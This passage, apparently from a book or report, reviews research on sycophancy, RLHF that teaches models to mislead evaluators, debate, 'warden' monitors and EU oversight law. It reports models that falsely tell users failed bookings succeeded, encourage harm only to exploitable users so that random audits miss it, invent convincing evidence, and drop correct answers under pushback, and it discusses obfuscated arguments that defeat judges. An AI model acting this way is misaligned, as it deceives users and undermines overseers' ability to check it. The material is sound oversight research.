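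RLHF began with ratings from paid annotators rather than users. Annotators usually have no stake in the answer, and a developer can give them guidelines, reference material and more time. Users know better what they wanted, but they care whether the answer favours them. Few users react to answers at all, and those who do often react before they can find out whether the answer was right.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on users' reactions. The researchers built a reward model that predicted whether a user would give a reply a heart emoji, which happened to about one reply in a thousand. They combined this with rewards for helpfulness and safety based on annotators' judgments, and tested the results on live users. Giving the heart reward a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and tripling that weight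 raised it by 28%. The replies became more positive and bubbly. When trained too hard to earn hearts, a model also learned to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", since users often left a heart when saying goodbye.

In Han and colleagues' results, the model's helpfulness and safety scores both fell as the heart reward was given more weight, although they say in their introduction that the model remained helpful and safe. The heart reward also penalised some justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request.

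Training on user feedback can teach a model to deceive and manipulate users as well as flatter them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which a booking assistant learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and rated the good news highly. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence, but only with users whose background suggested that they would reward it. It did so even when such users made up only 2% of the total. The model treated everyone else properly, so a developer who sampled its conversations at random would mostly have seen good ones. The users were themselves language models that the researchers had told how to react, so the experiment shows that training can produce this behavior when exploitable users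 exist, but it doesn't measure how common such users are.

Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an AI judge's scores. They picked values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the judge favour agreement. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasised these values than when the instructions played them down.

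A developer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from adding sycophancy, but applying it requires a reliable way to detect such endorsements during training. A model might learn to avoid triggering an imperfect detector, for example by selecting facts that support the user's belief without stating agreement.

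### An experiment on misleading evaluators

Wen and colleagues set out to show that ordinary RLHF, with no instruction to deceive, makes a model better at misleading the people who check it. They trained two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One, based on Llama 2, answered two-choice questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its answers. The other, based on Deepseek-Coder, wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset.

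For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because they had seen that people checking code rely on a few simple tests.

They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, though it was usually too long to finish in that time. The students had ten minutes per question and could run the code. Everyone earned more for correct judgments.

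| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The higher false approval rate is worrying because people approved more answers even though the answers were hardly any more correct. A higher rate alone would not be a great worry, since training that fixes the easy errors would also raise it. In the second row, evaluators were wrong more often after training than if they had tossed a coin.

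People were still trying to check the trained models' work. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so people relied on their own tests, and some of its faulty programs passed all of them.

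### What the critics found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-ran the reading task as a first step towards building on this experiment. Reward again rose without accuracy rising, but their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to the code, which cut each passage to roughly 480 tokens (words or pieces of words), when the average passage had about 5,000. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened texts, and it classified about 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable.

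The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it. When a model can't find the answer and its judge can't check the argument, training can teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the set-up for one of the three experiments, the reading task with general preferences. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, the reward rose during training and so did accuracy, from 49%, which is no better than guessing, to 72%. In the original set-up, accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

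They also tried the newer model and the reasoning step with the story cut again. Accuracy barely rose above chance, so the missing text mattered. But the pattern they call reward hacking, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, didn't return. This is hard to reconcile with their summary, where they attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text. The change of model or the reasoning step must have helped prevent it.

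The programming task had a milder form of the fault. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused evaluators. Chandna and colleagues didn't repair and re-run this task or the other reading experiment. They also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody has measured whether the repaired model misleads people less.

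They report that Wen's team defends the limited information as a realistic part of the design, since real evaluators often can't read everything either. That is true of many evaluators, but it's a poor defence of the paper, which presented the training as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction.

### What remains of the claim

The experiment no longer supports the claim that standard RLHF makes models misleading. Within its limits, its finding about people still holds. They approved many more wrong answers after the model received the training used in the experiment, even though they tried just as hard. The experiment is best read as showing what can happen when a model is rewarded for an argument its judge can't check.

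The most important case for oversight is one where an AI system may well be able to find the right answer but its judge lacks the time or knowledge to check it. This case lies between the two set-ups used by Chandna and colleagues, who gave the full story to both the model and its judge or to neither. Wen's programming task comes closer, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward depended on only two easy tests. That makes it the strongest part of the original evidence, though it comes from ten students and one small model.

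Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They doubt that the experiment reveals much about training on annotators' ratings. The evidence roughly supports their position. Training on users' quick reactions has visibly gone wrong at OpenAI and, on a smaller scale, at Meta, while the effect of careful annotation is still uncertain.

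### The most accurate version got the worst ratings

If approval is a poor guide, it should sometimes rank a less accurate system above a more accurate one. Naveed and Fain tested this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy first, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. They told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. All four did about equally well on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with no user pressure. But their results differed widely on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer.

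| Version | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA under pressure | Discussions in which people changed their opinion | Gain in writing score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 36.1% | 0.34 |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% | 37.7% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 35.7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 38.9% | 0.24 |

The last two columns come from experiments with people. In one, 200 people talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as a four-day working week. In the other, 198 people used one of the versions to get feedback on two emails they had written. The differences in both columns are small enough to be due to chance.

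People in the policy discussions nevertheless rated the objective version lowest. On 5-point scales, it scored 0.78 points lower for respect than the version with no special instructions, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the uninstructed one, which already agreed with users a good deal. A developer who relied on these ratings alone would therefore have a reason not to make the uninstructed version less sycophantic.

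Naveed and Fain's results don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because they measured accuracy on one set of tasks and ratings on another, and a question about the working week has no correct answer. The instructions also changed the model's tone, not just its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed. A warmer version that was equally firm might have closed the gap.

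### Asking "Are you sure?"

An overseer who doubts an answer can also challenge the system that gave it. This works well with a person who defends sound answers and gives up bad ones. But a system that changes its answer whenever anyone objects will give up both, so the overseer can't tell from the change whether the original answer was sound.

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model judged whether 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, were genuine. When Jittham followed up with "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer", the models changed 4% to 11% of their verdicts, and every model became slightly less accurate.

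When someone said he thought the model was wrong and named the opposite verdict, the models changed 15% to 34% of their verdicts. They switched from the right verdict to the wrong one in 13% to 27.5% of all trials. Average accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points, from 60.4% to 54.2%.

An overseer can usefully compare how often the models gave up right verdicts with how often they gave up wrong ones. On average, 19.4% of trials went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right. Since the models began with about 60% right, they gave up roughly 32% of their right verdicts and only 15% of their wrong ones. But those changes should have cut accuracy by 13 points, about twice the reported drop, so the figures don't quite fit together. If the reported drop and the total number of changes are both correct, the models gave up about 26% of right verdicts and 24% of wrong ones. Either way, an overseer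 could not take backing down as a sign that the first verdict was wrong, or holding firm as a sign that it was right.

The models might look better on a different task. People barely beat chance at spotting fake reviews, and it isn't foolish to reconsider a near-guess when someone disagrees. The models are also old.

Newer models still abandon correct answers when given arguments against them. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option, without social pressure. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. Extended reasoning might have helped the models keep their answers, but the researchers had switched it off.

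Reasoning at length might not do enough to stop a model from giving in to pushback. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes models that reasoned at length through eight turns of pushback. In the strongest reasoners, the most common failure was that the written reasoning stayed correct while the final answer changed to a wrong one. An overseer who read the reasoning could notice the mismatch, but one who looked only at the answer would think her challenge had exposed a mistake.

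Aamir (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found that pushback corrected about 13% of wrong answers to trivia questions, but the same pushback turned about 42% of right answers into wrong ones.

Making models stubborn would create a different problem, because an overseer must be able to correct a system that is wrong. Jittham suggests that challenges should distinguish correcting a fact from stating a preference. A hospital's system can follow a doctor's instruction to prescribe the lower dose and still report that its evidence favors the higher one.

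## What helps people judge AI advice better

An overseer learns little by asking an AI system whether it is sure, so she needs another way to catch its mistakes. She can change how she reaches her own decision, bring in a second AI system, or hope that developers and lawmakers make the first one easier to oversee. Some of these remedies clearly help, but several work by changing how often people follow the AI, without necessarily improving their judgment of when to follow it.

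### Answering before seeing the advice

The easiest remedy is for the overseer to write down her own answer before she looks at the AI's. A radiologist who sees the software's all-clear first may never look for a shadow on the left lung, but if she has already noted one, she will notice that the software didn't flag it. If she also keeps her answer from the AI, a sycophantic system can't simply repeat it.

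How well answering first protects people from bad advice depends on whether the AI argues for its answer or only states it. Jones and colleagues had everyone answer first and state their confidence, and participants still accepted 71% of the wrong answers that an AI argued for in conversation. When the AI gives only a prediction, people tend to make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled data from ten studies and found that people whose own judgement conflicted with the AI's switched to its answer in only 34% of cases when it was right, and in 20% of cases when it was wrong.

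Committing to an answer before consulting the machine seems to help people when the machine gives only a label or no output, though it also seems to make them somewhat stubborn. It seems to help much less when the machine's output includes arguments. The one direct comparison of the two orders described earlier, among doctors and laypeople looking at skin, found no detectable difference in final accuracy.

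### Keeping the two judgements apart

Berger and colleagues propose going further, so that nobody has to judge AI advice at all. They call their procedure a hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case without the person's answer.
3. If the two answers agree, that answer stands.
4. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and settles it.

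Nobody reads an argument from the AI, so it can't persuade anyone, and it doesn't know what anyone thinks, so it can't flatter them. The accuracy of the tree follows from the accuracy of the people, $p_H$, and of the AI, $p_{AI}$, if all of them make their mistakes independently:

$$\pi = p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})\,p_H + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H$$

The three terms are the probabilities that the first person and the AI are both right, that only the person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with her, and that only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the terms are 56%, 9.8% and 16.8%. They add up to 82.6%, which is higher than the accuracy of either a person or the AI alone.

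Berger and colleagues tested the tree on more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers used existing data rather than running the tree live, combining answers people had given without AI help with the AI's answers in every possible pairing. They then compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice in the usual way. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

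The tree takes more of people's time, because the AI and the first person disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and each disagreement needs a second person. It helped weak performers most (8 points, compared with 1.9 for strong ones). A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge first and call in a senior doctor only for the disagreements.

### Why the tree does worse when the AI is wrong

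The average gain is net of a large loss. Per 1,000 cases, the AI disagreed with the person and was right in about 210 and wrong in about 130. For those cases, the table uses the average rates that Berger and colleagues report.

| Who was right | Cases | Correct with ordinary advice | Correct with a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 210 | 71 | 149 |
| The person | 130 | 104 | 61 |
| Total | 340 | 175 | 210 |

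The tiebreaker settles 35 more disagreements correctly, but someone who always sided with the AI would also have got 210 right. On these averages, the tree only makes people as accurate as the AI, although it was more accurate than the AI in some of the datasets.

Tiebreakers were also hardly better than advised people at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity works out at about 0.48, compared with 0.43 for people who received advice. They did better mostly because they sided with the AI more often, and it was right 77% of the time. The equation above is too optimistic because it assumes that people's mistakes are independent of the AI's. People often get the same cases wrong as the AI, and when the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker chose its wrong answer 53% of the time. If the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, the case never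 reaches a tiebreaker.

When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice-taking and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. The tree still suits a clinic that wants as many correct diagnoses as possible, but it is much less suited to a regulator who wants people to catch a good system's rare mistakes. It also works only on questions with a short list of possible answers, so it can't easily settle a disagreement over a legal strategy or 2,000 lines of code.

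### Warnings, training and explanations

General warnings about people's weaknesses are simple to give but seem to do little. A banner warning about flattery lowered people's trust in a chatbot but barely changed what they concluded from it. Simulated users who knew that their chatbot might flatter them still did somewhat worse than those with an impartial one.

There is little evidence that training helps. Neither the trial of AI-trained doctors nor the experiments in *Confirmation bias* had an untrained group for comparison, but *Confirmation bias* did compare trained people with the AI itself. In one of its experiments, 192 people answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They spent a median of 18 minutes on a tutorial that taught them to cross-examine a chatbot, for example by asking for specific facts first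 or by presenting each possible answer separately as a true-or-false question. The researchers told them that the AI was right most of the time. It answered three of each person's four questions correctly, so anyone who always deferred to it would have scored 75%. After about seven minutes of questioning per problem, people scored 71%. Offering a £6 bonus for good questioning made no detectable difference.

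Cross-examination sometimes worked. People reached the right answer in 72 conversations about questions that the AI had originally got wrong. In 40 of them, they caught the AI contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from its replies. In another 20, the AI gave the right answer this time. But the chatbot was a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and newer models probably contradict themselves less.

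Half of the participants read the AI's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This made them more cautious. Talking to the AI multiplied the odds they gave to its answer by about three, compared with about five for the other participants. They were also more accurate when the AI was wrong. But their overall accuracy wasn't clearly better (73%, compared with 69%), and the probabilities they gave for their answers were, on the whole, further from the truth.

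Even looking things up may not help, because someone who searches for support for a plausible mistake will often find it. In a second experiment in *Confirmation bias*, people researched an AI's answers online, some with guidance from the AI on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

Explanations give the overseer something to examine, but in the skin-cancer experiment, written explanations made laypeople follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong. Berger and colleagues looked at 16 versions of AI explanations, including highlighted words, heat maps and similar examples, and found no clear sign that they helped people tell good advice from bad. Explanations did not make dermatologists more accurate than plain advice did.

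An explanation can be seen as the adviser's case for its own answer, so an AI that gets better at explaining also gets better at defending its mistakes. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI judges question a single AI adviser and found that the judges became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive. When two advisers argued for opposite answers, greater persuasiveness made the judges more accurate.

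### Two advisers instead of one

The second arrangement is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI picks the winner. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program, where one system writes the code and another looks for faults. The critic claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The coder defends the function by tracing the calculation, and the critic objects to one step, which relies on a library of existing code. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version.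 A human judge can check the version number in a minute without understanding the rest of the code.

Khan and colleagues provided the first strong evidence that debate helps human judges. The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and they hadn't. Over three rounds, the debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked whether each quotation was genuine. Judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 78% with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. People with no help were right 60% of the time. Letting the judges ask questions during the debate didn't improve their accuracy.

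The verified quotations probably mattered a lot. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could have made up a story in which the wrong answer was right, and a judge who hadn't read the real story couldn't have known.

Later experiments used harder conditions and found smaller gains. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims such as whether home-made cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. Half of the participants held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". About half of their participants started with a false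 belief about the general topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

| Experiment | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% (separate unaided test) | 88% | 60% (same test) | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Rahman and colleagues found that people often followed a single adviser even when it was wrong. In 140 sessions, the adviser argued for a wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one, and only 49% of them kept it. In 83 sessions, it argued for the right answer to someone who had started with a wrong one, and 75% accepted it. People were therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to switch to the adviser's answer when it was right as when it was wrong. Among people with mainstream views,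 23% of sessions with a single adviser ended with the person abandoning a right answer, compared with 9% of debates. Debate also seemed to help people with sceptical views, but for them its advantage over a single adviser could be due to chance.

The gain that Carro and colleagues report is less certain than it looks. The percentages correspond to 53 right answers from 92 judges, which isn't clearly better than chance. If some judges switched answers at random, their accuracy would also rise from 41% towards 50%. However, another 127 people read debates before discussing them in a group, and 63% chose correctly. Across both sets of judges, about 61% were right, which is hard to attribute to chance. The group discussion itself added nothing, but counting the judges' votes seemed to help, perhaps for the same reason that independent judgements help in the confirmation tree.

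Judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. In the same study, judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, though they made up only about a quarter of the total. An overseer could accept those judgements and send the rest to an expert.

### What debate has to beat

In all three experiments, the single adviser was an easy baseline to beat because it argued for the wrong answer half the time, so nobody could do well by deferring to it. Someone who always deferred to a real adviser that chose its own answers and was right 90% of the time would also be right 90% of the time, far above the 58% to 70% that judges reached in the two later experiments. *Confirmation bias* raises this objection, so its participants faced an AI that they knew was usually right.

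An adviser that is wrong half the time is still a reasonable test of the situation where the overseer has no idea whether the system is trying to help. Debate looks useful in that situation, and also when an adviser's record is poor or unknown. There is little evidence that debate works better than accepting a reliable system's answers to everyday questions.

Companies would also like to replace the human judge with a weaker AI, since people are slow and expensive. Results are mixed. Carro and colleagues found that reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable about a narrower use, in which a weak AI judge supplies the rewards for training a stronger model. It also describes earlier work by Engels and colleagues, who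 compared four oversight methods. Debate was the most successful when the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system was fixed, but every method failed more often as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Arguments too long to refute

A deeper objection is that a dishonest debater may be able to build an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Mathematicians can show that a very large number has factors without finding them. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two primes, and a debater insists that it is prime. The debater splits this into two claims, that the number has no factor between 1 and some number X, and that it has none between X and its square root. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but identifying it would be a step towards factoring the number, and both debaters may be unable to do that.

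In this case the honest debater could explain the test that shows the number has factors. In other disputes, the honest argument may be as long and delicate as the dishonest one. One debater then claims that every step holds, the other claims that some step must fail, and the judge can't settle it with spot checks. If one of 100 steps is false, a judge who checks five at random will miss it 95% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it arose naturally in earlier experiments.

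In one form of debate, a prover breaks a claim into smaller ones. The critic, called the estimator, doesn't have to find a false one and only gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. If neither side can locate the flaw, the prover can't show that any of the estimates is unreasonable, and her argument fails. For example, if the estimator gave each of 100 independent steps a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true would be 37%.

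An honest argument with 100 indispensable steps would fail in the same way, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept. They prove that an honest prover can win if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Several independent tests of a program make a stable argument that it works, because the conclusion remains well supported if one test turns out to be uninformative. Long chains of deductions are often unstable, so the procedure rejects some true conclusions in order to exclude false ones.

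This is a mathematical result, and it assumes that a human judge reliably answers the small questions at the end. Three of the co-authors found and fixed an error in an earlier version of the main theorem. The experiments with human judges used debates of a few hundred words, so they provide little evidence about how people would handle an argument deliberately made too hard to follow.

### A third party in the conversation

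Debate requires a second system that argues the opposite case. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tried a lighter approach, using a "warden" AI system that reads a person's conversation with an AI adviser and sends the person private notes when it detects signs of manipulation. The warden can't block or change anything the adviser writes.

They tested it with 120 people, each of whom made four decisions after a chat of 9 to 11 turns. Participants decided which of two candidates to hire, which of three funds to invest in, whether to present a bold or a safe business plan, and how much of their computer to open to a coding assistant. The adviser was honest in two of the four decisions, chosen at random, and in the other two it had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest broker's fee. Half of the experiment compared people who had a warden, an older and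 weaker model than the adviser, with people who didn't.

The dishonest adviser succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Its success rate fell by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for computer access and 38 for the business plan, but only 19 for hiring, a drop that could be due to chance. Giving the adviser the person's personality scores didn't clearly make it more persuasive, which is consistent with the weak effects of personalisation in political experiments.

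A fall of 35 points is large compared with anything that warnings or training have achieved. One reason may be that the notes were specific. In the computer-access task, a note explained that the assistant was asking for the person's entire home folder, which a simple website didn't need. In simulations where AI models replaced the human decision-makers, dishonest advisers succeeded 23 points more often when the warden could only report a risk without explaining it. The researchers didn't repeat that comparison with people, so they can't rule out that participants were more careful simply because they had a watcher.

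### When the warden is wrong

A warden also raises false alarms. When the adviser was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes flagged an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the person. In the investment task, it flagged an honest broker for emphasizing the fund with the best expected return, which encouraged people who already wanted to avoid risk to choose a worse fund. Some false alarms did little harm, such as those that led people to offer the coding assistant a single file instead of a folder.

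Whether a warden is worth having therefore depends on how many advisers are dishonest. Let $q$ be that share, and suppose that being manipulated and rejecting good advice are equally bad. The warden does more good than harm if

$$35q > 8.6(1-q)$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 20%. Few people's chatbots are trying to cheat them that often. If manipulation is ten times as costly as a missed piece of good advice, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. That makes a warden sensible for a conversation with an unknown company's sales agent and hard to justify for a recipe.

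Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, although most had little experience of such systems. Wachowiak and colleagues didn't test a warden with a hidden goal, but it would have a private channel to someone who thought it was protecting them. The overseer would, in effect, have shifted their trust from one machine to another. The arrangement is safer if the two systems come from different companies, because they are then less likely to share a fault or a hidden goal.

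The warden's instructions also focus more on bad behaviour than on bad answers, listing signs such as false urgency, guilt, growing pressure and suspicious claims. A polite adviser that recommends the wrong dose by mistake shows none of these signs, except perhaps suspicious claims, and a weaker model may fail to detect that the dose is wrong. Simulations suggest that a warden can recognise manipulation without being as capable as the adviser. The weakest wardens cut dishonest advisers' success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, and the strongest cut it to 10.8%. But the simulated decision-makers followed the warden's notes much more closely than people did, so these figures probably overstate the protection.

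### Changing the adviser

Developers could also reduce the number of errors that overseers need to catch. In the simple model of a reviewer who approves 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, halving the AI's error rate from 10% to 5% would lower the share of approved answers that are wrong from 3.4% to 1.6%, even though the reviewer is no better at spotting errors.

The leading companies now publish what they want from their models. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that models should serve what people value, within limits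 OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what they value. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed style guidance because it believes more capable models need judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

Flattery is a hard case for such a rule because what people ask for can differ from what they value. The café owner whose plan double-counts revenue may ask for encouragement, but she presumably values staying in business. A model that interprets her intent well will tell her about the error, but one that interprets it superficially will praise the plan and can still appear to be following instructions.

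In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to tell even white lies. It also asks Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and to protect their ability to reason for themselves. Anthropic suggests a test for manipulation: if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This test would rule out a false deadline, but it might not rule out a long list of accurate, one-sided facts, which an adviser could admit to using without embarrassment.

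Developers can publish rules for their models, but only testing can show whether the models follow them. Anthropic and OpenAI both test their models for sycophancy. These tests measure what the models write, not whether users judge advice better. Naveed and Fain came closest to testing the effect on users, and their accuracy-first chatbot had no clear benefit for its users.

### What EU law asks of overseers

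Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. It also obliges the companies that provide these systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

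These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to systems used in listed areas such as education and asylum, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Even then, someone who asks a chatbot about blood results at home won't have an official overseer, because the duties in Article 26 don't cover personal use.

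Critics reply that human review can be a formality, with a person signing decisions that a machine has in effect made. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat Article 14 as a duty to display a notice about automation bias. The experiments with warnings suggest that such a notice would achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should be read as requiring more, because it calls for effective oversight, and a measure can't meet that standard if nobody has checked whether it works.

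Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the Act requires the provider to make overseers aware of automation bias, even though the hospital or employer using the system controls much of what causes it, such as workload, fatigue and working conditions. A provider can build an excellent interface but can't stop a manager from giving each reviewer 400 cases a day. They think courts could plausibly read Article 26 as giving employers a similar duty, although the article doesn't mention automation bias.

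A provider worried about fines might also make overseers too skeptical of AI advice, for example by attaching a note of doubt to every recommendation. Overseers would then overrule good advice more often, which would harm their employer and the people whose cases they got wrong. The Act does not mention a bias toward rejecting AI advice.

Enforcement would be difficult because one wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias, since a careful reviewer can make the same mistake. Showing a pattern takes many decisions and an independent way to tell which were wrong, and people may disagree about the right answer to questions such as whether a hiring process was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine records for signs of inattention, such as approvals that came too quickly. An employer could get better evidence by slipping cases with known answers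 into the queue and counting how many of the AI's wrong answers its reviewers approve. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require such a count.

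## Whether to trust a persuasive argument about very high stakes

An employer can test reviewers on cases with known answers, but nobody can do this with a claim that a technology will end civilisation. People may still have to judge such claims, including ones from AI systems. An adviser might argue that a virus experiment could start a pandemic, that a new AI system is safe enough to run a power grid, or that a technology would bring such vast benefits that each month of delay causes deaths.

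People judging such arguments lack feedback above all. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the study of existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) as a field with extreme stakes, slow feedback on accuracy and few good stand-ins for long-run outcomes. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people told good advisers from bad mostly by learning the correct answers. But someone who hears in 2026 that humanity will probably die out by 2100 won't learn whether that is correct in time to use the answer.

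Precedents are scarce too. An insurer can price the risk of a house fire because thousands of houses burn every year, but there is no record of other civilisations that built powerful AI. A listener could wait for more evidence before acting on an ordinary claim with so little support, but waiting feels irresponsible when billions of lives seem to be at stake. As a result, people feel the most pressure to act on the claims they are least able to check.

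### Being convinced as evidence

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1% chance that a planned experiment will cause a catastrophe. She then hears an argument that it will, can't find a mistake, and feels convinced. How much she should raise her estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely she is to feel this convinced if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 1% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 99, and then hears an argument that convinces her. If the argument was ten times more likely to convince her if the claim is true than if it is false, the odds become 10 to 99, or about 9%. But if it came from a skilled persuader who convinces people like her 90% of the time when he is right and 80% of the time when he is wrong, the ratio is only 1.125, and her estimate should rise to about 1.1%. An awkward speaker who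 convinces 30% of people when he is right and 5% when he is wrong has a ratio of 6, so he should raise her estimate further, to 5.7%.

She therefore thinks the conclusion is almost certainly false, even though she can't fault the argument. Sometimes she has more to go on than her feeling of conviction. A mathematician who has verified every line of a proof, for example, doesn't need to ask how persuasive its author is. But the calculation applies to anything taken on trust, which is usually most of an argument about the next 50 years.

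### How often a persuader wins when wrong

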